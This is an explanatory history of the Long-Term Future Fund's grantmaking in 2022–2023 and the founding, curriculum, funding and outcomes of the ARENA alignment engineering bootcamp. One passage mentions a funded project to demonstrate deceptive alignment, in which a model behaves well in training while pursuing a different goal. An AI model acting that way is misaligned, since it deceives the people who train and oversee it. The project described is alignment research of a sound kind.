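# The Long-Term Future Fund and the early ARENA alignment engineering bootcamp

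## The fund, the founder and the courses behind ARENA, up to 2022

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a bootcamp in London that teaches machine learning engineering to people who want to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Callum McDougall founded it in 2022. ARENA scheduled its ninth cohort for October and November 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), now closed, was a donor-funded grantmaker that supported work on global catastrophic risks, mainly from AI. In 2022 it gave many small grants to people trying to enter alignment research.

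Much of that research involves writing code for experiments on neural networks. In their September 2023 report on ARENA's second cohort, O'Rourke and McDougall called hands-on engineering experience a "massive bottleneck" for starting a career in AI safety. Their participants told them that undergraduate courses had not covered the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and people who tried to learn alone often lacked support. O'Rourke and McDougall were describing the need for their own course, so their account is better evidence of why they ran it than of how large the shortage was. But the LTFF acted on much the same view. Its grant lists for the period include dozens of upskilling grants, which let a person study or practise full time before doing research or engineering work.

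### How the fund took decisions

The LTFF was one of several funds inside EA Funds, a platform that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Donors pooled their money, and the fund's managers chose the recipients. By far the largest donor was Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which supplied about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022.

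People could apply at any time. Applications averaged 69 a month in 2022, roughly double the rate of late 2021, and the median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. Each application went to one fund manager, who investigated it and judged whether it met the fund's threshold for funding. Managers rated applications numerically but had no common method for doing so. One insider guessed that they made an explicit cost-benefit estimate for only 5% to 20% of grants. Another manager more often compared an application with an imagined grant that was only just worth making. If the application cost three times as much, the manager asked whether it would do more good than three of the imagined grants.

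This left a lot to individual judgement. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, doubted the direction of much of the alignment researcher Alexander Turner's work. He still recommended funding Turner, because Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka had expected from an approach he thought fruitless.

After the assigned manager adjusted an applicant's budget, fund chair Asya Bergal and EA Funds director Caleb Parikh reviewed the amount. For a stipend, a common starting point was 70% of what the person could earn for similar work in industry, so someone who could earn $100,000 a year would get about $35,000 for six months. Managers usually left a request unchanged if it was close to that figure, and they were more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one.

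The fund looked for signs that applicants for upskilling grants could do the work, such as past experience, credentials or a remarkable application. It had little evidence about what happened to recipients later. It made at least one upskilling grant in 2019 but did not make large numbers of them until about 2021. In 2023 the managers still had no public figures on how many recipients had moved into useful work, though their informal checks had left them fairly optimistic. The fund published its grants in an online database and periodic payout reports, but recipients could ask to be left out of the public reports.

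### McDougall's route to ARENA

McDougall did research before he turned to teaching. In early 2022 he joined a team mentored by the alignment researcher John Wentworth at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers try out research projects. *Selection Theorems* (McDougall, 2022) collects the team's posts, which he wrote with Lucius Bushnaq and a third colleague. The project continued after the camp with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA).

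They studied modularity, the degree to which a system divides into mostly independent parts. Animals have separate organs, such as hearts and livers, but neural networks produced by simulated evolution tend not to be modular. The team wanted to know why, partly because people would find a modular network easier to understand and control. They began by trying to reproduce a 2005 experiment by Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, in which small networks evolved to detect whether a grid of eight pixels had a pattern on the left *and* one on the right. When Kashtan and Alon kept switching the task between "left and right" and "left or right", they got networks with a separate module for each side. McDougall's team got non-modular networks under a wide range of settings, whether or not the task changed. They suspected that switching back and forth between the same two goals favors networks specialized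 for that particular switch, but they had not ruled out that their version of the experiment had failed to find the modular solutions.

On 24 April 2022, McDougall (2022) asked readers of *Skilling-up in ML Engineering for Alignment* to fill in a survey on the best ways to gain engineering skills. He was writing for Cambridge Effective Altruism, a community organisation that saw two ways to get more engineers into alignment, either recruiting experienced ones or training undergraduates and others who already cared about the problem. The survey was about training, the approach ARENA later took. In August and September, his name appeared on announcements for an introductory course on existential risks, a practicum in explaining alignment research and an "accountability programme" for people studying AI safety.

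Another course, the second run of the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), changed McDougall's career. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research held it in August 2022. McDougall later recalled that he quit his job after the course and began working on alignment full time, although he was not yet ready to apply for full-time posts in the field. In another comment he wrote that he had chosen mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour, over a career in finance. His earlier alignment research had not made much of an impression on him. He gave a large share of the credit to MLAB's contacts and sense of community, alongside the skills it taught.

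ARENA followed within about two months. One participant, Cody Rushing, kept a public record of his exercises, *ARENA-work*, in which he dates them from October to December 2022 and calls the course the "2022 Virtual ARENA program". Those dates fit McDougall's remark in the autumn of 2023 that the first run was about a year old. McDougall counted only five full-time participants. Rushing's label suggests that at least some people followed the course remotely, so the first "cohort" may have been a looser group than later ones. The first run seems to have had little publicity, as the earliest post about ARENA on McDougall's Effective Altruism Forum page is the April 2023 call for the second cohort.

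### Three sources for one curriculum

McDougall had very little time between leaving MLAB and opening ARENA, and he used existing material for the course. O'Rourke and McDougall say the curriculum was modeled on MLAB and on a deep learning curriculum by Jacob Hilton, a researcher who worked on language models at OpenAI. Both sources had already shaped the first run. For the interpretability part, they drew heavily on open-source material by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had worked at Anthropic.

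By 2022, people were using Hilton's curriculum for independent study. Its numbered topics start with transformers and scaling laws (how performance changes with the size of a model and its training data), with interpretability eighth, and it sets exercises as well as reading. One student who worked through it alone spent about 134 hours on six and a half topics, found the exercises close to real research, and wished for a study partner. In November 2022 the LTFF gave Simon Möller a six-month stipend to move into AI safety by working through the same curriculum and then doing a project. ARENA first taught a version of the curriculum to a group during those months.

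It is unclear exactly what ARENA took from Hilton. McDougall has credited other people for most of the exercises whose origin he describes, so Hilton probably influenced the choice of topics more than the exercises themselves. ARENA did change the setting, putting learners in a room together with teaching assistants, and it broke the subject into smaller guided steps.

MLAB's influence on ARENA is much clearer. McDougall (2024), in *How ARENA course material gets made*, wrote that most of ARENA's first chapter, which covers the basics of neural networks, is based on MLAB's exercises. Redwood Research ran MLAB, a three-week bootcamp, in January and August 2022, and afterwards had no plans for a third. It aimed to teach people interested in alignment the machine learning skills most relevant to research on reducing existential risk from AI. Other organisers also soon ran their own versions,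 including a two-week one for about ten people in Oxford that began in late September 2022 and a winter bootcamp in Boston early the next year.

ARENA also kept MLAB's habit of teaching through exercises and its view of the final project's purpose. McDougall said that the capstone project, the open-ended work at the end of the course, was meant mainly to give people engineering skills and practice in working as a group. The organisers did not at first plan to push for safety topics. He recalled that Redwood's own project suggestions at the second MLAB were all either about interpretability or unrelated to safety.

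The largest changes were in length and access. ARENA advertised a six-week course for its second cohort, similar to MLAB but with deeper coverage and more supervised project work. It put the exercises for that cohort in a public code repository, whereas Redwood shared its curriculum on request.

Nanda contributed software and worked examples. In 2022 he began TransformerLens, a code library that lets a researcher read and alter the intermediate values inside a transformer, and he published tutorial notebooks that combine explanation with runnable code. McDougall credits these notebooks as the basis for several sections of the transformers chapter. One set of exercises covers indirect object identification, a small grammatical task in which a language model given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy and colleagues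 had traced how the small language model GPT-2 does this. McDougall first learned of the work from a talk at the second MLAB, and later explained it to participants at the Boston bootcamp. He started the exercises from a demonstration notebook by Nanda and built the rest by replicating their paper. By April 2023, ARENA was using the exercises as its sample of the course.

Other people also contributed. David Quarel worked on many sections of the reinforcement learning chapter, which covers systems that learn by trial and reward. The curriculum already included this subject in 2022. By week six, Rushing was learning its basics, and he later trained a program to balance a pole on a moving cart.

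### Learning by writing the code

In an ARENA exercise, the participant usually fills in the important missing part of a function and runs a ready-made test on it. On most days, participants do a little reading, then work in pairs and ask a teaching assistant for help when both are stuck. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* warns solo learners to expect to be stuck more often and for longer.

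The attention step of a transformer makes a good example, since participants build a whole transformer themselves. A transformer handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Attention is the step that moves information between them. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets how much of the second token's value goes into the result for the first. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into tables *Q*, *K* and *V*, the formula is

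$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}+M\right)V$$

Here *d* is the length of each query and key. The mask *M* adds zero to the score where a token may draw on another, and a huge negative number where the other token comes later in the text. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one.

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the second has the query (1, 1, 1, 1). The keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) for the first token and (1, 1, 0, 0) for the second. Multiplying the query by each key, entry by entry, and adding the products gives scores of 4 and 2. Since *d* is 4, the participant's code divides both scores by 2, which leaves 2 and 1. Softmax raises *e* to each of these, giving 7.39 and 2.72, and divides by their sum, so the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the tokens' values are (10, 0) and (0, 10), the result for the second token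 is about (7.3, 2.7). The first token can use only its own value, so its result is (10, 0).

The test feeds the same inputs to the participant's function and to a correct one and compares the outputs, because the typical mistakes do not crash the program. Forgetting to divide by the square root of *d*, for example, gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12 and a result of (8.8, 1.2), which looks plausible. If the participant forgets the mask, each token can draw on the ones after it, so a model being trained to predict the next word can copy the answer. Once the function passes, the participant combines it with the other parts of the network, trains the resulting transformer, and moves on to interpretability exercises, which involve looking inside such models.

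McDougall writes such exercises by first replicating a result himself, often over one intense weekend, and leaving notes in the notebook whenever something confuses him. Then he cuts the code into pieces, each meant to test one idea. The places where he got stuck often become hints. For indirect object identification he needed path patching, a technique in which a researcher swaps the signal along one route through the network and watches how the output changes. Path patching has many variants, some complicated, so he made the simplest the first exercise. Because passing a test is a dull reward, he also tries to end each section with a satisfying result, such as a plot or some text from a model.

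A research manager at MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, argues in *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* that the exercises are too small and self-contained. Each has one correct answer and comes with tests already written, while a researcher has to choose the experiment, set up the infrastructure and work without being sure of the result. The description is accurate, and ARENA left most of that harder practice to its less structured days and the capstone. The critic also points out that researchers now write code with the help of language models, which makes fluency in coding less scarce than judgement. That was much less true in the autumn of 2022, when Rushing and the five full-time participants were working through the first version.

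## What the Long-Term Future Fund's records show for 2022 and 2023

No grant for ARENA appears in the LTFF's published list for January 2022 to April 2023, a period that includes ARENA's first run and the call for applications to its second. Kathryn O'Rourke, who wrote the second cohort's report with McDougall, is not among the named recipients. McDougall appears once, for research he began before ARENA existed. None of the roughly 260 one-line descriptions contains the word "bootcamp", and the two that mention skills in "ML engineering" describe stipends for anonymous individuals.

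EA Funds' database also shows no ARENA grant among 99 entries from the second to fourth quarters of 2023. These entries come from all four of the platform's funds, and 48 are LTFF grants. One entry from another fund is for a similar course. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that build up the effective altruism community, gave Oliver Hayman and Rio Popper $16,627 for "a small version of MLAB in Oxford". A course of that kind had started in Oxford in September 2022, a year before the quarter listed for the grant, so the money may have been for that course or a later one.

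Neither set of entries covers the EA Infrastructure Fund's grants from 2022, the year ARENA began. Both sets are small compared with EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which lists 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025. Open Philanthropy made the earliest known grant to ARENA itself. It recommended $18,800 and dates its first support to February 2023, about two months after the first run ended.

### Grants to people around ARENA

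McDougall appears once in the records, in May 2022, when the LTFF awarded $125,000 to him, Lucius Bushnaq and Avery Griffin to investigate the origins of modularity in neural networks. The project continued their work from AI Safety Camp. This grant may be the funding they credited to the Centre for Effective Altruism, because CEA and EA Funds were then part of the same charity. The fund published only the total, so McDougall's share is unknown. The fund approved the grant three months before he took the MLAB course that led to ARENA, so it can't have been for the bootcamp.

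The fund kept funding research on modularity after McDougall turned to teaching. In September 2022 it gave David Hahnemann and Luan Ademi $26,342 to work on the topic for six months, and in January 2023 it gave Bushnaq $72,560 for two people to look for mathematical definitions of modularity.

Several other recipients had links to ARENA, but the LTFF paid them for other work. David Quarel, who worked on the reinforcement learning chapter, received $5,613 in January 2023 for a project with the Cambridge AI Safety group. The group wanted to demonstrate deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing a different goal. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi received $32,000 in April 2023 for four more months at MATS in London. His subject was "cyborgism", the use of language models to extend a human researcher's own thinking. Simon Möller received a $65,000 stipend to work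 through Hilton's curriculum.

The LTFF funded training programmes as well as individuals. It gave MATS $316,000 in June 2022. Fund manager Caleb Parikh later wrote that junior researchers had very few chances to try alignment research at that time, and that many had to find mentors through cold emails or conferences. In March 2022 the fund gave Jessica Cooper $234,121 to try out a London organisation that aimed to increase the number of AI safety researchers tenfold. It spent $72,500 on stipends for participants in the 2023 AI Safety Camp, and $4,300 so that two researchers could attend a Redwood Research programme on mechanistic interpretability.

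A request from ARENA would therefore have been ordinary for the fund, but McDougall may never have made one. The first run was small and used existing exercises, so it may not have cost much.

### The case for funding Joseph Bloom

The LTFF's payout report for the period mentions ARENA once, in its explanation of a $50,000 grant to Joseph Bloom in February 2023. The grant was for six months of research on circuits in decision transformers. A decision transformer is a transformer trained to choose actions, such as moves in a simple game. A circuit is a group of connected parts in the network that together carry out one computation.

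Thomas Larsen, the fund manager who explained the decision, first discussed Bloom's earlier work, which had found circuits in a decision transformer trained on a simple task. Larsen thought the write-up was solid and said it had changed his expectations about the kinds of mechanisms reinforcement learning produces in a network. He particularly liked Bloom's discovery of "preference directions", patterns in the model's internal numbers that seemed to correspond to its preferences.

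Larsen hoped such work would help with "retargeting the search". If a network contains a part that searches for ways to reach a goal, researchers might be able to find that part and give it a different goal. He thought this would require a much better understanding of the search circuits. He also considered interpretability work on reinforcement learning neglected and very relevant to safety.

ARENA was used as evidence about Bloom himself. A referee had placed him among the top three ARENA participants and called him very motivated. Only the first run had taken place by February 2023, so if the referee was comparing him with its five full-time participants, that ranking is weak evidence. It probably mattered less than the research, which Larsen could read himself.

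Larsen then considered what Bloom would do without the grant. He expected Bloom to look for money elsewhere and, if that failed, to try for a research engineering job at an organisation such as Redwood Research or Conjecture. Larsen would have preferred Bloom to take such a job, because he thought people were generally more productive inside an organisation than on their own, and he encouraged Bloom to apply. But he expected all of these organisations to turn Bloom down because competition was strong, and in that case he thought independent research was well worth funding.

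This complicates the argument for ARENA a little. O'Rourke and McDougall blamed a lack of engineering experience for keeping people out of AI safety, but Larsen doubted that any of the organisations would hire Bloom, even though he had taken ARENA and produced a promising result. In early 2023 a shortage of jobs was also holding people back, and the LTFF paid some of them to keep working in the meantime. Bloom later received more funding, and Anthropic mentioned his work in an update that May.

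### What the lists can leave out

The public record has been incomplete by design since 2021, when Bergal, Habryka and colleagues announced in *July 2021* (2021) that the fund had made public reports optional for recipients. EA Funds opened its searchable database in October 2022. calebp's announcement, *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database* (2022), promised the fund, recipient, amount and a summary for every public grant. The summaries in the 99 entries from 2023 are only 5 to 31 words long, often too short to tell whether a "6-month stipend" paid for a course, private study or research.

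*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the payout report for the 16 months from January 2022, reports 327 grants paid. It also states that 52 grantees, whose grants totaled $1.41 million, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. Their requests explain most of the gap between the 327 grants and the 260 or so in the list. Some of the 52 may have received more than one grant.

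About 70 of the listed grants are anonymous, and it can be hard to tell whether they funded ARENA participants. In October 2022, for example, the LTFF gave someone $8,720 for three and a half months of "ML engineering skill-up". ARENA's first run, which began that month, taught these skills, but so did Hilton's curriculum and many online courses. ARENA participants could also have paid their living costs from other anonymous upskilling grants.

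A grant to run ARENA would be harder to miss, because even an anonymous entry includes a description of the work. None of the anonymous entries from August 2022 onwards describes running a course. If the LTFF did fund the first cohort in this period, the grant must either have a very vague description or be unreported. ARENA had no obvious reason to ask for secrecy. In the comments under the report, an insider explained that most people who asked for privacy did not want others to know of their association with effective altruism, whereas McDougall advertised ARENA on the movement's forum.

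Fund managers disagreed about how much privacy to allow grantees. The next payout report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), described 25 grantees who had asked for anonymous reports and 13 who had asked for no report at all. Linchuan Zhang, its main author, had become slightly more opposed to anonymous grants over the previous year. The fund had intended them for personal matters and for research that would be dangerous to publicise, but Zhang suspected that some people now asked for anonymity only because having a public funder was inconvenient. At least one other manager disagreed with Zhang.

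The fund referred two applications, together worth $501,000, to other funders in the first period and at least two in the next. Any grants those funders made would be in their records, not the LTFF's.

Even the published entries are easy to misread. The payout report dates a grant by the month of the decision, while the database uses quarters, so a grant from April 2023 belongs to the first report but shares its quarter with grants in the second. Names and amounts are not enough to match entries between the two sources, since Cindy Wu received separate $5,000 grants in May 2022, for a summer project, and in the second quarter of 2023, for summer research. The amounts also sometimes conflict. Solomon Sia's grant for work on the regulation of prediction markets is listed as $71,000 in the explanation of the grant and $138,000 in the list. The fund recommended $13.0 million in the first period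 but paid out $12.16 million, partly because it had not yet paid some of the grants it had approved.

### Less money from late 2022

ARENA's first run coincided with a change in the fund's finances. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to effective altruism, collapsed in November 2022. At the end of that year, as money for long-term causes became scarcer, the LTFF raised its standard for funding applications. If the managers' ratings were consistent over time, the new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022. McDougall's modularity grant and the large MATS grant came before the change, but Bloom had to meet the higher standard.

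The two payout reports show the effect:

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Total paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Paid per month | about $760,000 | about $488,000 |
| Average grant | about $37,000 | about $38,000 |
| Share of applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Grantees with no public report | 52 ($1.41 million) | 13 ($529,819) |

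The average grant hardly changed, so the fund saved money by rejecting more applicants. Applications also rose, to about 90 a month in early 2023.

The funding shortage was worst in the summer and autumn of 2023. On 3 July the fund had $992,871 in reserve, roughly what it had been spending each month that spring, and it wanted to raise at least $10 million for the following year. It put on hold about 40% of the applications that had met its higher standard, choosing the weakest. At least one person who applied in April had received no reply after four months and two further emails, and Parikh's team apologised for missing the emails. Open Philanthropy offered $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to $3.5 million, and the donors gave enough to claim all of it. The standard for funding peaked around September and had returned to its early 2023 level by the following spring.

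During the same period, the managers became stricter about funding mechanistic interpretability, the field of Bloom's project and much of ARENA's teaching. Zhang and colleagues explained that other organisations were now hiring and funding in that field, partly because of advances that LTFF grantees had helped make. The managers wanted to encourage technical work on other approaches.

The size of individual stipends also drew questions. Bloom's $50,000 for six months is equivalent to $100,000 a year. If all of it was pay, set at the fund's usual 70% of an industry salary, the managers would have expected him to earn about $143,000 a year in industry. One reader of the payout report asked why the fund didn't base stipends on academic pay, since so many recipients were doing academic kinds of research. Another replied that universities compensate staff partly with prestige and job security,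 which the LTFF could not offer.

Habryka gave two reasons for paying roughly 30% less than industry. Much lower pay would send talented people to companies, and higher pay would attract applicants who wanted an easy income with little supervision. After FTX collapsed, he was no longer sure and thought the fund might have to pay less and accept losing some people, because so many good projects could no longer afford their old stipends.

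The rule also led to very different grants for similar activities. Chu Chen received $96,000 for a year of technical study, while Luca De Leo received $14,000 for a year of study and related projects. Local wages probably explain part of this, because the managers started from what a person could earn where they planned to work. A reader whose organisation treats patients in rural Uganda wrote that it could treat more than 50,000 people with $100,000, enough to fund one person's AI safety work for six months. He still welcomed the fund's detailed explanations, and thought that he and the fund shared an aim but favoured different causes.

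### Did the upskilling grants work?

In the comments on the payout report, a reader asked what fraction of recipients of upskilling grants were doing useful work in their field several years later. The fund could offer only its informal checks, but it said that larger evaluations were under way and that it hoped to have results to share within a few months.

The fund at first said it lacked long-run data because it had made such grants for only a year or two. The reader pointed to the 2019 grant, which gave Orpheus Lummis $10,000 to study AI techniques and safety before a doctorate. The fund promised to tell the people working on the evaluation about the early grants. It was trying to bring in outside evaluators to reduce bias, although they would probably still come from the effective altruism community. Another reader wanted to know the success rate because it would affect how often they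 advised people to study independently.

The results had not appeared by the time of the next payout report. In that report, Zhang and colleagues listed nine recent pieces of writing by the fund and its managers, none of which evaluated upskilling grants. They described the outcomes of some individual grants, but warned that the ones they highlighted were unlikely to be typical.

The fund supported work on sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks the activity inside a language model into parts that people can interpret more easily. Logan Smith had received $40,000 every six months for two years, and the LTFF also funded Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the team's paper. Zhang considered the work of the independent researchers and of Anthropic among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023, and believed that Anthropic had later hired some of the independent researchers the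 fund had supported in this area. A senior researcher who saw a draft strongly disagreed about the independent work, believing that only Anthropic's study, published at around the same time, had provided enough evidence for others to build on. Zhang found the objection plausible but lacked the technical background to settle it.

These were research grants to people who could already produce results, so their success is weak evidence of how someone who spends six months learning to write the code would do. A proper evaluation would also have to estimate what recipients would have done without the money, as Larsen tried to do for Bloom. Many were capable and already determined to enter the field, and some would have found another way in.

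## The first two cohorts, to the summer of 2023

### The first run

McDougall ran the first ARENA course with Matt Putz in the last three months of 2022. They do not seem to have published its exact dates, a timetable or a survey, so the best evidence comes from two people who took it. According to Rushing's notes, he first built an image-recognition network, then a transformer that could reverse numbers and, after about 25 minutes of training on free hardware, write imitation Shakespeare. In the second week he tried to recreate GPT-2, which still wasn't working properly on 8 November. He then replicated scaling laws, took a break and returned for reinforcement learning.

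In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph Bloom thanked Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, for hosting the course and Jacob Hilton for weekly calls with the participants. Some people followed this first run remotely. It is unclear how many joined besides the five full-time participants, or how McDougall and Putz chose them.

Bloom's post describes his capstone project, the same research that Thomas Larsen praised when he explained the LTFF's $50,000 grant. ARENA therefore mattered more to that decision than the referee's ranking of Bloom suggests. The course gave him a reason to do the project and nearly all the code for one step of it. However, Paul Colognese suggested the topic, and a regrantor, someone who gives out money on a donor's behalf, had also supported Bloom.

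Bloom studied a simple game in which a player must reach a green square without hitting a wall or a moving obstacle. He first trained an ordinary reinforcement learning program with the ARENA code, then trained a small decision transformer on records of that program's games. A decision transformer takes a target reward as part of its input, so he could direct the same model to win, lose or merely survive.

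The model had two attention heads, copies of the attention step that work side by side. Bloom disabled them one at a time. Without the first, the model entered the green square from above when it was set to lose. Without the second, it walked into obstacles when it was set to win.

He traced part of this to the way the game numbers its squares. Each square has one number for the object on it and another for its colour. For the square directly in front of the player, the model's preference for moving forward over turning right included

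$$0.27 \times \text{object} - 0.742 \times \text{colour}$$

A wall (object 2, colour 5) gives −3.17, a strong push away. The goal (object 8, colour 1) gives 1.42, but an obstacle (object 6, colour 2) gives 0.14, a slight push *towards* a collision. The second head corrected for this when the target reward was high. Bloom called the analysis a proof of concept and practice. He had removed some standard parts of the transformer to make it easier to study, so the result is only weak evidence that the method would work on larger models.

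In autumn 2023 McDougall wrote in the comments under ARENA's report that all five full-time participants had gone on to work that excited him. Between them, they had interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, worked with the alignment researcher Owain Evans, joined MATS, and taken an interpretability job at the open-source research group EleutherAI. One had funding for independent research on how to elicit knowledge from a model. This is a good record for a first attempt, but people willing to study alignment full-time for weeks might well have found such work anyway.

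### Six weeks in Moorgate

The second cohort, ARENA 2.0, ran from 22 May to 30 June 2023 in a WeWork office in Moorgate, central London, which ARENA shared with MATS. Conjecture was involved in both programmes. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) records a $245,000 grant to the company in April for a London extension of MATS.

ARENA closed applications on 5 May, 17 days before the start, and expected 15 to 25 participants. Sixteen people later answered the exit survey, but the organisers did not publish a headcount. They planned to pay each participant $3,000 to $4,500 for the six weeks and cover travel, lunch and dinner. Bloom's LTFF grant, by comparison, came to about $11,500 per six weeks. Participants worked nine to five on weekdays with paid teaching assistants, and people who knew one chapter well could teach it and study the others.

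The first five days covered the basics of neural networks. Participants wrote convolution functions, which slide a small filter across an image to look for a pattern, and used them to build an image-recognition network. They also wrote their own version of backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to change each weight in a network to reduce its error. Suppose a network multiplies an input of 3 by a single weight of 2 to get 6, but the right answer is 5. The squared error is 1, and it rises six times as fast as the weight does (twice the error of 1, times the input of 3). The program lowers the weight by a small fraction of that rate. If the fraction is a hundredth, the weight becomes 1.94 and the answer 5.82, which is closer to 5. In a deep network, backpropagation applies the same calculation layer by layer, from the last to the first.

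The next eight days covered transformers and mechanistic interpretability. In the four compulsory days, participants built and trained a transformer, then searched a two-layer model for induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. After a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" once, these heads make "Potter" more likely when "Harry" appears again. For the other four days, participants could choose to trace how GPT-2 handles indirect objects, study small models that check brackets or do modular arithmetic, or replicate Anthropic's results on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

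The seven days on reinforcement learning began with the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a program must learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. Participants then used two standard algorithms to balance a pole on a cart. A deep Q-network learns to estimate the future reward from each possible action, while proximal policy optimisation adjusts the program's choices directly but limits how far they can change at once. Near the end, participants applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to transformers like those they had built. RLHF trains a language model towards answers that people prefer.

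Participants spent four days on training at scale. They compressed a model by storing its numbers as 8-bit integers, wrote code that spreads training over several processors, and tried two existing software libraries that do the same. That left six weekdays for the capstones.

### What the exit survey found

O'Rourke and McDougall judged the course mainly by the exit survey, which had no comparison group and relied on participants' reports of their own progress. To make the career questions more concrete, the organisers took common goals from the application forms and asked whether ARENA had helped with each.

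| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I gained practical skills for my ideal job | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| I have more valuable connections in alignment | 13 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The capstone made independent research clearer and left me better prepared for it | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| I gained knowledge that had been holding back my career plans | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| I am more confident that I fit the alignment field | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

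Participants were much more confident that they had gained skills and contacts than that they belonged in the field. Some may already have felt they belonged, because ARENA selected people who knew about alignment. Others may have found that technical work suited them less than they had hoped, which is useful to learn within six weeks. Several became more interested in AI governance, which surprised the organisers, and others became more eager to apply for grants for independent research.

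Interpretability was the most popular chapter, with median scores of 9 out of 10 for both intellectual challenge and well-structured material. Reinforcement learning scored 7 for challenge and 6 for structure, while training at scale scored 7 and 5. People who had hoped to learn about RLHF or training at scale said they had learned a little, and wanted to build more from first principles instead of using libraries that hid the details.

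O'Rourke and McDougall thought these chapters did worse largely because fewer people had tested the material. This is plausible, since in late April, a month before the course began, ARENA was still looking for paid help to design parts of both. They planned to get more feedback from specialists, move the most important material on training at scale into other chapters, and have participants write more of the code from scratch.

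Most participants also said that without ARENA they couldn't have learned the material on interpretability or training at scale, and gave this a rating of 8 out of 10. This was the closest the survey came to measuring counterfactual impact, or the difference the course itself made. But people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done, and most of the exercises were free online. The organisers acknowledged that other programmes taught these skills, although places were competitive and online study was often less rigorous. They planned to contact participants about six months later.

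### The capstone projects

The organisers could judge the course by the capstones as well as by participants' opinions, and they said the results far exceeded their expectations. They published a sample of the projects they found most impressive, so the typical capstone may have been more modest. For future courses, they wanted standard reports to assess understanding, originality, teamwork, communication and code quality.

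*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* describes one of these projects. Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. The network in this project steers a mouse through a maze towards some cheese. In training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area at the top right, so a network that learned to head for that corner could do about as well as one that learned to find cheese. When researchers moved the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes still went to the corner.

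The participant looked at the network's last convolutional layer, which has many channels, each the output of a different filter. Many of the channels had a clear meaning, such as "go up" or "go left". Following these led to the cheese when it was in the usual area, but often led to the top-right corner when it was elsewhere. This suggests that the failure may be traceable to particular channels, although they might only be passing on a mistake made earlier in the network. The participant called the result "nothing groundbreaking" but probably an important step towards understanding the network.

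Another project studied how language models bring together information from many places in a long text to answer a question about it. In *Understanding the information flow inside large language models*, cozyfractal and another participant worked on a way to map these movements, an idea that came from their mentor, Alexandre Variengien. They drew conclusions about how models store relevant information across a long prompt and then gather it. They did the practical work in one week and admitted that it lacked formal rigour, so it is more a method worth developing than an established result.

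The LTFF was already paying some of the people who helped with the capstones. Bloom was one of two mentors for the maze project and talked individually with most of the participants about capstones and independent research. His grant probably covered those weeks. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, whom the fund was supporting at MATS, helped mentor another group. The fund had paid both of them to do research, but ARENA benefited because they were available.

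By late September, nearly half the participants were still working on some form of their capstone. OpenAI's evaluations team had hired one participant, and another had reached the final rounds for a research engineering job at DeepMind. Several had gone on to a summer research fellowship in Cambridge, while others returned to university or applied for grants. Recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic had also asked the organisers about promising participants. It was too early to expect many jobs, because a lot of participants were still undergraduates.

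### Whether to run it again

O'Rourke and McDougall wanted to run ARENA again but had doubts, first about the cost. Open Philanthropy recommended $223,569 to Conjecture to host the programme and $146,165 to AI Safety Support. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — AI Safety Technical Program* (2023) dates the second grant to May 2023, the month the course began. If both grants paid only for this cohort, and it had between 15 and 25 participants, each place cost roughly $15,000 to $25,000. That was less than the average LTFF grant, but many of those grants supported someone for six months or more. Stipends for 25 people at the highest rate would have used less than a third of the money, so most of it must have gone on other things, such as desks, food and staff.

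The organisers thought they could keep most of the value on a much smaller budget, partly by using cheaper desks at the London Initiative for Safe AI. ARENA planned its third run there for January 2024 and cut it to four weeks.

The organisers also argued that teaching in person helped people who never came to London, because it was one of the fastest ways to find faults in the exercises. By September, more than 2,800 people had visited the site that hosted them. In a MATS group led by Neel Nanda, 6 of 15 members rated the ARENA material among the three resources that had helped them most. The organisers accepted that good free material made a place on the course slightly less valuable.

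Another worry was that positions at the leading AI safety teams were rare and highly competitive. O'Rourke and McDougall believed there were enough to make ARENA worthwhile, and cited the OpenAI hire and the DeepMind finalist. Two people are weak evidence for this, especially since one did not yet have a job. O'Rourke and McDougall also hoped participants would move on to research programmes such as MATS, which would give them more training but leave open who would eventually employ them.

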